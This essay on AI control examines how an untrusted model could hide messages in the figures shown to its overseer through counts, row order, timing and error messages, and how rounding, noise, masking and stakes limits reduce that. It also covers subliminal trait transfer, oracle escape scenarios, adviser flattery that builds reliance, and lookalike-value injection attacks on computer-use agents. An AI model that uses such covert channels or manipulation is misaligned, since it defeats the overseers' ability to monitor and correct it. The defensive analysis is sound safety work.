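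Follow-up questions then need new records. These are expensive in most sciences, but an AI can easily write another 10,000 reports on different software. Using new reports protects the overseer against patterns that arose by chance in the first set, but not against deceit, because the same model can plant the same pattern again.

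## How much hidden information can statistics carry?

If an overseer fixes every question in advance, the model cannot steer the questions, but it still influences the answers. Its influence through those answers is limited to what the figures the overseer sees can convey.

### Counting the possible answers

An exact count of the yes answers has 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most 13.3 bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to AI agents, points out that this calculation needs no statistics. If the input fully determines the output, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs that can occur.

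Twenty exact counts over 10,000 reports can carry up to 266 bits, enough for a short sentence of about 33 characters at 8 bits each. The model can reach that limit only if it can set each count independently, for example when the extractor answers twenty separate yes-or-no questions about each report. If the extractor sorts the reports into 20 categories, the counts must add up to 10,000, and the limit falls to about 196 bits.

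The amount of hidden information also depends on which statistic is used. If each of 10,000 reports gets a whole-number severity score from 0 to 10, the total can be any whole number from 0 to 100,000, so the exact mean carries up to 16.6 bits. The median can take only 21 values (the whole numbers and the points halfway between them), so it carries at most 4.4 bits.

The limit on hidden information falls only slowly as the adversary's share of the corpus shrinks. An adversary who wrote 100 of the 10,000 reports, and knows what the others say, can produce 101 different counts, or 6.7 bits. An adversary who wrote all 10,000 could shift the percentage 100 times as far but send only twice as many bits.

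### What rounding and noise remove

Rounding a count to the nearest 1,000 leaves 11 possible values, or 3.5 bits. The overseer can still tell 20% from 50%, but not 18% from 22%.

Milder rounding can remove hidden capacity without removing information the overseer needs. Suppose 20% of 10,000 pieces of software have a serious flaw, and the program prints the exact count. The model can choose any count from 1,950 to 2,049 and the percentage will still round to 20. Choosing among these 100 values conveys 6.6 bits. Twenty such counts can carry 133 bits, or about 16 characters, even though every rounded percentage is true. If the overseer needs only whole percentages, the program should therefore print only those.

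Random noise also reduces the capacity. Let X be the true count and Y the figure that the program publishes after adding noise. The information that Y carries about X is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the published figure, meaning its unpredictability in bits. H(Y | X) measures how unpredictable the figure remains to someone who already knows the true count, so it is the entropy of the noise alone.

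Laplace noise with scale λ has an entropy of log₂(2eλ), which is about 5.8 bits for λ = 10. The model sends the most information if it makes all the counts about equally likely, which gives Y an entropy of roughly log₂(10,001) ≈ 13.3 bits. The difference, about 7.5 bits, is roughly the most information the model can send.

This calculation treats the count as continuous and ignores noisy figures that fall below 0 or above 10,000. Both simplifications have little effect, because the noise is wide compared with the gap between neighbouring counts and narrow compared with the whole range.

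Noise of this scale gives each report differential privacy with ε = 0.1, which implies a general limit of 1,443 bits for 10,000 reports. Calculating the capacity of a particular statistic can give a far tighter limit.

The 7.5 bits are an average that a sender can approach only by spreading a message over many figures, with redundancy to correct errors. A single noisy count carries slightly less if the message has to arrive reliably. If the sender uses values 93 apart, a reader can identify the right one 99% of the time. The range fits 108 such values, so one count can carry 6.8 bits.

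| How the program publishes each count | Most bits per count | Most bits in 20 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 13.3 | 266 |
| With Laplace noise of scale 10 | about 7.5 | about 150 |
| As a whole percentage | 6.7 | 133 |
| To the nearest 1,000 | 3.5 | 69 |
| As "above 5%" or "not above 5%" | 1 | 20 |

### Measuring the worst case

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much of a secret a program's output reveals. At first, researchers measured this mainly with averages like the one above. In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith showed that an average can hide a serious leak.

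Suppose a secret number is 80 bits long. One program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. Another always prints the last 11 bits. The first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, whereas the second always leaves 69 bits to guess. Yet the first looks safer if we measure only the average leak, which is about 10.2 bits for the first program and 11 for the second.

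Smith proposed measuring min-entropy leakage instead, which is based on the chance of guessing the secret in one try:

leakage = log₂(best chance after seeing the output / best chance before).

In the overseer's case, the secret is the model's hidden message. If the model picks one of a million messages at random, someone who sees a single whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 has at most a 101 in a million chance of guessing it.

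For exact and rounded counts, the maximum min-entropy leakage equals the capacity, since both are the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For a noisy count, the maximum leakage is higher than the capacity, at about log₂(1 + 10,000/(2λ)). With λ = 10, this is 9.0 bits, so a cautious overseer should budget 9 bits for each noisy count instead of 7.5.

*GIF* (2026), which cites Smith's paper, extends this kind of measurement to the computations inside language models. The randomness in a language model's answers may remove some information, but *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* warns that analysing the program's language does not usefully describe that randomness. The paper recommends restricting the output from outside instead, as the overseer's software does when it accepts only "yes" or "no".

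### The same limit applies to facts and messages

Ideally, the figures would carry facts about the software but no messages from the model. A limit on capacity can't separate the two, any more than a lower ε could. The condition of the software influences what the model writes, and the text determines the figure. If T is the condition of the software, X the corpus, Y the figure and C the capacity, then

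I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C.

The figure can carry at most C bits, which limits both what the overseer can learn about the software from it and what the model can send through it. If the overseer could learn from the figure which of 101 percentages is true, a dishonest model could report any of the 101. If the overseer asks only whether the share is above 5%, the model has only two choices, but an honest model can give the overseer at most one bit of evidence.

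Rounding makes the statistics less useful once it removes digits that the overseer would use. Sending fewer bits also doesn't guarantee less harm, as Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner. The overseer of an untrusted AI has a similar problem, although the overseer worries about messages coming in rather than data going out. Both want to restrict what an untrusted party can send.

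Some of the leaks that Lampson lists are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others are harder to spot. The program could encode data in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program running at the same time can detect the slowdown. Lampson called the last kind a covert channel, meaning one not intended for communication. Adding noise to such a channel doesn't close it, because a sender can use error-correcting codes to get information through slowly.

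The bill is much like the overseer's percentage. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would need much stronger measures.

Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into a channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list and let the owner accept or refuse the order. An overseer can't mask the percentage this way, because a percentage the overseer set in advance would contain no information about the software. But the overseer can mask everything else, including when the percentage arrives and how it looks on the page.

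Where masking takes too many resources, Lampson suggests accepting some leakage and limiting the channel's capacity. Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who can check only that a bill is roughly plausible. That customer can guarantee only that the total leak is at most the channel's capacity times the number of messages. An overseer can likewise track a leakage budget by adding up the bits in every figure published from a corpus.

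### How much leakage did security standards allow?

The US Defense Department made this approach official guidance in its 1980s computer security criteria. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, distinguishes storage channels, where one program writes something that another can read, from timing channels, where one program changes how quickly another gets a response. Analysts look for such channels, estimate how fast each could carry information, and then decide whether to close, slow or monitor it. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* later explained these requirements to manufacturers and evaluators.

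The guideline lists a rate above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It lists less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, but recommends that systems be able to monitor any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. It allows some leakage because slowing a channel often slows the computer for legitimate users too.

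These limits are too generous for an overseer. At one bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits in a day, or 10,800 characters, enough for more than three of the model's reports. The guideline was meant for computers that run continuously and may hold large amounts of secret data, so a limit on the rate made sense. An overseer who needs twenty figures can limit the total number of bits instead.

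### Channels outside the number

Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, in *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, showed that a system that protects its answers can still easily leak information in other ways. They studied databases that let outsiders submit questions and add noise to the answers. In one attack, the attacker submits a question whose answer is always zero, but which makes the program pause for a second whenever it comes across an embarrassing record. The delay reveals whether such a record exists, even though the noisy answer reveals nothing.

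Unlike their attacks, which use hostile questions on honest data, an overseer asks honest questions about hostile reports. But those reports can also affect how a program runs. For example, a long or confusing report may take the extractor longer to process. If the answer could arrive at any second within an hour, the delay could carry up to 11.8 bits, almost as much as the exact count.

| Channel | How the reports could affect it | Remedy |
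|---|---|---|
| Timing | Some reports take longer to process | Release the figures at a time fixed in advance |
| Missing answers | Some reports make the extractor return nothing valid | Replace each missing answer with a fixed default |
| Errors | An error message quotes the text that caused it | Show one standard message and keep the logs unread |
| Order | The program sorts the rows of a table by their results | List the rows in an order fixed in advance |
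| Format | The number of digits or the row labels depend on the text | Fix the layout, digits and labels in advance |
| Cost | The bill depends on how much text the extractor processed | Pay a fixed price, or keep the bill from the overseer |

The order of twenty rows can carry about 61 bits of hidden information, because there are 20! possible orders. If the program rounds twenty counts to the nearest 1,000 but sorts the rows by the exact counts, the order can restore much of the information that rounding removed.

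Missing answers are harder to deal with because the overseer has a good reason to know how many there are. But publishing that number alongside the number of yes answers allows about 50 million combinations, or 25.6 bits, nearly twice as many bits as the yes count alone. Counting every invalid answer as a yes, which is the cautious choice, and publishing only whether more than 1% of the answers were invalid adds just one bit to the yes count.

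Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz that uses similar remedies. It splits each question into small computations that each process one record, and gives each the same fixed amount of time. If a computation runs late, Fuzz stops it and uses a default value. Fuzz also calculates how much of the privacy budget a question will use before reading the data, so a refusal for lack of budget doesn't depend on the records. Questions take longer to answer as a result of these measures.

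The noise can itself leak information. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes how the time a program takes to draw the noise can reveal something about the noise's size, and how the last digits of a noisy figure can reveal the true value. If the overseer's count leaked in this way, its capacity could rise from 7.5 bits back to 13.3. Whole-number noise avoids the problem with digits, and a fixed release time hides how long the draw took. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) notes that the usual definition of differential privacy does not cover such side channels.

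Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system. An overseer can make the search easier by keeping the system simple. If the extractors and the counting program run on a separate machine, and the overseer receives only one page in a fixed format, few routes remain to check. Watching for suspicious messages would be a weaker defence, since Schroeder de Witt cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, capable AI systems can build covert channels that a passive observer cannot practically detect.

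### Can numbers pass on a model's traits?

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can pick up another model's traits by training on numbers that have no apparent connection to those traits. This seems to suggest that even plain numbers from an untrusted AI are dangerous. The fullest account is the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

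In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, ten times over. The student started from the same model as the teacher. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards.

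Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Another teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences. Its student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student model trained to imitate those numbers shifts in nearly the same direction, and so comes to love owls too. When the researchers reversed this shift in trained students, more than half the effect disappeared. Different models represent ideas in different directions, which would explain why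 traits rarely pass between unrelated models.

The link between a trait and the numbers seems to be largely accidental. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student models. If the numbers had carried meaningful associations, such as nines for a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, it became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

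Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found it fragile. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time, but only 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instructions it had seen in training. They also concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model.

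*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned that second conclusion. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. With 500,000 sequences, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of sequences was much less effective than adding new ones.

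The effect extends beyond preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on its teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it stayed far below the teacher's accuracy of 97.6%. A student built on a different model didn't improve.

These findings are less alarming for the overseer's percentages, which differ from the teachers' sequences in several ways. One difference is that the percentages can carry much less data. A sequence of ten three-digit numbers can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 such sequences can carry about a million bits, almost 4,000 times as much as twenty exact counts.

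Naming one of 16 animals takes only four bits, so the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. The way the student receives the data matters more. When Cloud and colleagues put the same kind of number sequences in a model's instructions instead of training it on them, its preferences didn't change. An overseer who sees a percentage, whether a person or an AI, similarly reads it without being trained on it. A person also doesn't share the model's internal structure, which the transfer depends on.

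Aggregation also destroys the pattern that the student learns from. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers in the sequences removes the effect. A count discards much more than the order of the answers, since it keeps only how many there were of each kind.

The danger returns if someone trains a model on the untrusted material. For example, an organisation might train its own AI overseer on the values extracted from each report, or on millions of published figures, and that overseer might be closely related to the model that wrote the reports. No experiment described here tested training on aggregates, so the safe course is to avoid it.

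More precise values could reduce the data such a transfer needs. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, studied a simplified case in which the trait is a known direction inside the model. Students given only the teacher's chosen numbers did not fully recover the direction even from tens of thousands of sequences, because each choice is partly random. Students given the teacher's exact probabilities for every possible next piece of text recovered it almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences. An organisation that keeps extracted values for later use should therefore store a yes or no for each report rather than the extractor's probability to many decimal places.

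## Are a few bits harmless?

Whether a few bits are harmless depends on what the overseer uses them to decide. A percentage rounded to a whole number carries less than seven bits, far too little for an argument, a threat or a flattering remark. But a false percentage can do as much damage as a persuasive report if the overseer acts on it.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a low-bandwidth oracle based on the idea that short answers are safer. Its operators list the permitted answers, after making sure that none could lead to the oracle's escape. The oracle can only pick from this list, which in the most extreme version contains just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

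The operators reward the oracle according to what happens after it answers. For example, they might give it a list of n companies and ask whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company ranks r-th, the reward could be (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The reward ends the episode, and the oracle must not optimize for anything beyond it. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually safe but dangerous together.

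Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but they need a 10-bit answer to their question. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half of the answer before they run the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles can produce 1,024 different messages, and the operators have vetted only the 32 possible halves. Each oracle can then supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if it leads to their release.

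Some questions are also dangerous because the oracle can bring about an outcome by predicting it. For example, a prediction that a share price will rise may attract buyers who push it up. The overseer's main question doesn't have this problem, because publishing a percentage doesn't change how many of the programs already have a serious flaw.

*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), a post offering $1,000 for safe and useful questions, gives the example of asking an oracle which of a million research projects to fund. The operators fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle if its choice has done better after a year. A reader pointed out a remaining danger in the comments. If one of the listed options would stop a hostile AI from taking over, the oracle may advise against it, because a hostile AI in charge could give the oracle its maximum reward.

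An overseer can copy only part of this design. Software can restrict the output to a list of 101 percentages, but nobody can dictate an untrusted model's goals. If the model wrote 10,000 reports, its goals may well involve every figure that the overseer will compute from them.

### How much can choosing the message raise the risk?

A short proof supports the intuition that short messages are safer. Suppose there are N possible messages, and message i would lead to disaster with probability dᵢ. Disaster here means whatever the overseer most wants to prevent, such as a hostile model gaining control of its own computers. If chance picks the message, with all N equally likely, the probability of disaster is the average,

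p = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N.

The probabilities dᵢ therefore add up to N·p. None of them can be larger than their sum, so even the most dangerous message leads to disaster with probability at most N·p. For a message of k bits, N is 2^k, so the limit is 2^k·p.

The proof holds however intelligent the author is. It also holds if the author knows more than the overseer about the overseer's situation, because the inequality is true in every possible situation and therefore on average. The author reaches the limit only if a single message contains all the danger.

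If a random message leads to disaster one time in a billion, the limits are as follows.

| What the overseer sees | Possible messages | Highest probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 in 500 million |
| One whole percentage | 101 | about 1 in 10 million |
| A 10-bit message | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| One exact count of 10,000 reports | 10,001 | about 1 in 100,000 |
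| Two exact counts | about 100 million | about 1 in 10 |
| A 30-bit message | about 1.07 billion | no limit |

Five whole-number percentages take up more than 30 bits, so even if p is one in a billion, the proof gives no protection for more than four of them. The proof is useless for ordinary text because a 3,000-character report has 2^24,000 possible versions, and p would have to be smaller than 1 in 10^7,224 for the limit to mean anything.

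The weak point is that the overseer has to estimate p. If the overseer rehearses the decision 1,000 times with random percentages and nothing goes wrong, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%, and 101 times 0.3% is about 30%. Confirming that p is below one in a billion would take about three billion rehearsals. With a single percentage, the overseer can instead decide in advance what to do about each of the 101 possible values. With five percentages, they would have to check more than ten billion combinations.

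### One bit at an important decision

Critics of oracles give an example where one bit is enough to cause harm. An AI writes a plan for curing cancer, and the plan needs a database. Two common database programs would work equally well, but one has insecure default settings that would eventually let the AI escape. The AI picks that one and truthfully lists its advantages. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the choice.

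The bound still holds in this example, but it gives no protection. A coin toss between the two programs would have led to escape half the time, so p is 1/2 and the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

One reply is that an AI restricted to a single bit can't choose where to use it. A long plan might contain 1,000 two-way choices, few of which affect security. To find an important choice and alter only that one, the AI must select from about 1,000 options, which takes about ten bits. If it can only choose between two complete plans drawn at random, it has one bit, and the two plans may well be equally safe.

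This reply doesn't help an overseer who asks a direct question, because the question itself ties the bit to an important decision. Suppose the overseer will release all the software without further inspection unless more than 5% of it has a serious flaw. A random whole percentage would lead to release about 6% of the time, since six of the 101 possible values are 5 or less. A model that wrote all the reports can get the software released every time. Replacing the percentage with "above 5%" or "not above 5%" cuts the message from 6.7 bits to one, but the model can still get the software released, and a random answer would now release it half the time.

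### False values of the right type

In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) raise a similar objection about AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Earlier defences, including Untrusted Content Masking, restrict the type of answer an agent can get about untrusted content. Seip and colleagues argue that even a single bit can steer the agent into doing what an attacker wants.

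They wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker supplies a false value of the right type. In some, the agent has to email a confidential sales report to a colleague, and the attacker has written from an address that resembles the colleague's. In others, it has to give a teammate called Alice Kim access to a software project, and a second account with the same display name also asks for access. In another group, a forum thread contains both a genuine download address and a malicious one, with fake replies supporting the malicious one. Requiring the answer to be an email address, user name or web address stops none of these attacks.

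Their own system, SA-CUA, adds a check against an independent source. The main model can't read a value taken from untrusted content, or use it in an action with consequences, until the value passes. First, a component that hasn't seen the value works out what it should be, using trusted sources such as the user's instructions, a contact book or an approved website. Ordinary software then tests whether the expected and actual values match. The attacker can make the check fail, but can't argue for the false value or choose what the software compares it with.

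The table compares SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, which commits to a plan before it sees the screen. All three used the model Qwen3.8-27B. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs, and the completion rates are averages.

| Test | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful extra steps: attack success | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful extra steps: tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
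| False values: attack success | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| False values: tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ten websites without attacks: tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The first two rows come from a separate set of 65 tasks, in which the attacker presented a harmful action, such as deleting a file, as a necessary step. CaMeL-CUA also stopped every attack, but it completed so few tasks that this is weak evidence for the safety of restricted answers.

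The attacks show that false values of the right type are dangerous, although none of them tested a single yes-or-no answer. The values were mostly names and addresses, which take more than one bit to write down. But once an agent has narrowed its question to two accounts, choosing between them takes only one bit, however long the names are.

More capable models resist such attacks better. Seip and colleagues tested two Claude models with the standard safeguards on ten tasks they considered hard. Opus 5 resisted every attack, while two succeeded against Sonnet 5, both emails from lookalike addresses.

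The check can keep the agent from completing a task when no independent source exists. For example, a buyer may want a laptop that meets a certain condition, and the seller's description is the only evidence of whether it does. This is one reason SA-CUA completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent when nobody was attacking.

SA-CUA also disallows yes-or-no answers about untrusted content, because they are hard to verify. Two unrelated user names almost never match by accident, but two unrelated yes-or-no answers match half the time. Shortening an answer limits what an attacker can convey, but also makes agreement with another source weaker evidence that the answer is true.

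A percentage is easier to check because the overseer can have independent testers examine 100 random programs before anyone sees the figure. If they find serious flaws in 20, the share among all 10,000 is probably between 13% and 29%, so a reported 3% would fail the check.

### One bit and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that one bit can steer even a perfectly rational reader who knows what the sender wants, so an overseer can't rely on careful reasoning to make a single bit harmless. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

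Suppose a judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, but not which ones. With no investigation, the judge acquits them all, because each is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With an investigation that reveals the whole truth, the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. It then returns "guilty" for 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. A defendant with this result is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and in the model the judge convicts in a tie, so the judge convicts all 60.

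The completely truthful investigation also sends one bit per defendant, so counting bits can't distinguish an investigation that convicts 30 guilty people from one that also convicts 30 innocent people.

The judge does no worse than without an investigation, since 70 of the 100 verdicts are right in both cases. In general, a rational reader who knows how the sender chooses messages can't expect to lose by reading them, because the reader can always ignore them. An overseer of an untrusted model has no such assurance, because they don't know what determines the model's output.

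The prosecutor's success also depends on being required to report honestly. A prosecutor who could lie would say "guilty" every time, and the judge would learn to ignore it. Similarly, an overseer who is certain that a model always wants approval can ignore its answer of "not above 5%". The danger is greatest for an overseer who trusts the answer more than it deserves.

The example fits better when the model influences the choice of tests and someone else reports the results honestly. This resembles the experiment in which an AI agent steered 50 analysts mainly through the choice of statistics. But the analysts didn't know that a coin flip had decided which options the agent would favour.

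Raising the standard of proof protects the judge without changing the number of bits. Suppose the judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least T. At least a fraction T of the people convicted are then guilty, and since only 30 defendants are guilty, the judge can convict at most 30/T people. That limit is 60 people, 30 of them innocent, if T is 50%, and 33 people, about three of them innocent, if T is 90%. The overseer can likewise demand strong evidence before taking a step that is hard to reverse.

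### Would fewer possible messages help?

Limiting the prosecutor to one bit makes no difference in this example, because the best investigation needs only two results. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never gains from sending more than a recommended action. If a rational reader has two possible actions, a sender can therefore achieve as much with one bit as with unlimited text. Real readers are not perfectly rational, so removing the text still protects them from arguments that work by bypassing their judgement.

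Fewer messages can weaken the sender when there are more actions to choose from. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, describe a loan officer who wants a bank's credit committee to approve loans. The committee can reject a borrower or offer one of two loans, each suited to a different kind of borrower. If the officer can assign three grades, they can recommend either loan or a rejection. With only two grades, the officer must drop one recommendation, and the committee approves fewer loans.

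They also prove a limit on how much an extra message can help the sender. If the sender's worst possible payoff is set to zero, going from k messages to k + 1 can raise the payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its current value. A third message can at most triple the payoff, and a 102nd can add at most 2%. In one of their examples, the sender gets everything it wants with eight messages but only an eighth of that with two.

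*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that when a sender has only a few messages, even getting within a fixed factor of its best result is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. An overseer shouldn't count on this for protection, because Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, found efficient methods for several natural cases, and a hostile model may need only a good strategy, not one provably close to the best.

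Limiting the reader's actions can work even when limiting the messages doesn't. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) studies a reader who can take the sender's preferred action only a certain share of the time. Suppose the judge can convict at most 40 of the 100 defendants, and the prosecutor would rather convict the guilty than the innocent. The prosecutor's best investigation then returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones, so 90 of the 100 verdicts are right, compared with 70 without a limit. If the judge could convict at most 30, all 100 verdicts would be right.

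Su and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a tighter limit never hurts the reader if the world has only two possible states, such as guilty and innocent, but sometimes does if there are more. Their result also assumes that the sender prefers the action to be right, which may not be true of a hostile model. Limiting how many programs the overseer can release without inspection would still cap the damage, but a hostile model might fill the quota with the worst programs.

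### When reliance grows with use

The dangers described so far can arise from a single answer. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk to a person, who is always free to ignore it. In this model, the danger comes from a gradual change in how often the person follows the advice. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, stops checking, and a year later can't find the way without it.

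Let R be the share of the time that the person does what the adviser recommends. After each message, reliance becomes

(1 − δ)R + η(1 − R).

The first term makes reliance fade at rate δ. In the second term, η measures how strongly the message builds reliance, and the factor 1 − R slows the growth as reliance approaches 100%.

The adviser seeks the person's approval, and people who rely on it more give it more approval for the same answer. In each round, it can give its most helpful answer, which doesn't affect reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that encourages reliance, for example through flattery. In one numerical example, flattery earns the adviser 0.1 units less approval in that round. The first flattering message raises reliance from zero to 1%, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade during a session, and the adviser values each round 5% less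 than the one before.

In a session of 15 rounds, flattery in the first round has 14 later rounds in which to pay off. The total gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than the cost of 0.1. A sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102. The best strategy for the adviser therefore contains no flattery in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. If the relationship never ended, the adviser would flatter for the first 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time.

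The example needs only three messages, the third being a recommendation to do what the person would have done anyway, so each round carries at most 1.6 bits. A limit on message size therefore wouldn't prevent the growth in reliance. Oberman also proves that it would be useless to test whether each message's influence stays within the person's current level of reliance. A message can change what the person does only when the person follows it, so every message passes the test, whether or not reliance is growing.

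The model is a mathematical argument with no data on real people, and the exact switching point depends on the chosen numbers. If flattery built reliance twice as fast, it would become worthwhile in sessions of seven rounds. The model also assumes that a person who doesn't follow the advice acts as if they hadn't heard it, but a real overseer might use a surprising percentage to form a plan of their own. Oberman's results on how much control a person loses also assume that the adviser can recommend any action the person could take, but a percentage can't do that.

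A bare percentage can't flatter either, but the driver's experience suggests that accurate figures can build reliance too. If the first 20 percentages agree with independent tests, the overseer may decide that the tests are a waste of money. The model could then answer the 21st question with a false figure. Helpful answers don't build reliance in Oberman's numerical example, so the example leaves out this strategy.

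Oberman considers two safeguards that the conversation can't weaken. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but doesn't undo earlier harm. Resetting the relationship often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, if the adviser cares only about approval before the reset. The overseer could apply a cap by always testing a fixed number of programs independently, however accurate the figures have been. They could apply a reset by giving each new corpus to someone who doesn't know the model's record.

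### Limiting stakes and totals

To make p small, the overseer has to limit what the answer can lead to, since shortening the answer doesn't do it. If the answer is a whole-number percentage, the overseer can write down the action that would follow each of the 101 possible values, then assume the model will pick the value with the worst result. If that result is a few wasted days, the figure is safe to use even if it is false.

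By this standard, 20 bits can be safer than one. Suppose the overseer divides the 10,000 programs into 20 groups and gets a yes-or-no answer about whether each group has an unusual number of serious flaws. Engineers inspect one group a week, starting with those marked "yes", and the company releases each group only after they inspect it. False answers can delay the discovery of a flaw by up to 19 weeks, but can't get any program released without inspection. The single bit is far more dangerous because the company uses it to decide whether to release all the programs uninspected.

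Limits on individual answers can fail when decisions interact. Suppose another department requires the company to release any group still waiting after ten weeks. Ten groups would then go out without inspection, and the model's answers would determine which ones. The inspection order and the ten-week rule may each have looked safe to the people who approved them. The two oracles with 5-bit answers pose the same problem. The overseer can avoid it only by considering the possible answers and their consequences together.

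The overseer can also set a budget for total harm. If each of 50 answers could cost at most $10,000, and no answer makes another more harmful, the total can't exceed $500,000, no matter how many bits the answers contain. Checking the result of each decision before asking the next question, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend for their oracles, helps keep the harms separate. The budget has to cover every corpus from the same model, since false answers about one set of programs can add to the effects of earlier false answers. It can't cover a decision whose worst case is unacceptable, such as giving the model wider access, so that decision needs evidence the model didn't write.

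## Can the AI's choice among answers be removed?

Limiting the stakes of a decision protects an overseer even if the AI picks the most harmful answer available. Another approach is to stop the AI from picking, because a randomly selected answer is much less likely to be the most harmful one.

### The shortest valid proof

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) imagines a hostile AI, far more intelligent than people, that can communicate only through a filter. It is asked to prove an open conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. Software can check whether a proof is valid, but a filter that passes on every valid proof isn't safe, because a theorem can have many valid proofs and the AI could choose one that also contains a threat or a hidden message.

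In Christiano's scheme, the filter therefore keeps the proof and reports only whether the AI supplied one that meets the stated conditions. The overseer releases the AI somewhere harmless after a "yes", destroys it after a "no", and puts the next question to a new AI. The questions go as follows:

1. Ask for a proof one symbol long, then two symbols long, and so on until the filter reports "yes".
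2. Ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the filter reports "no", the first symbol must be 1.
3. Settle each later symbol in the same way.

Suppose the only valid proofs of up to four symbols are 0110, 0111 and 1001. The filter reports "no" for lengths one to three and "yes" for length four. It then reports that there is a proof beginning with 0, none beginning with 00, none beginning with 010, and one that reads 0110. After eight questions, the overseer has the alphabetically first of the shortest valid proofs. If the AIs always supply a proof when they can, they cannot deliver 1001, even if it contains a dangerous message. A commenter, jimrandomh, describes the aim as removing every degree of freedom except correctness.

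The filter also has to hide how long each AI took. Christiano suggests accepting messages only during the first ten minutes and always reporting after exactly ten minutes, so that the delay can't carry information.

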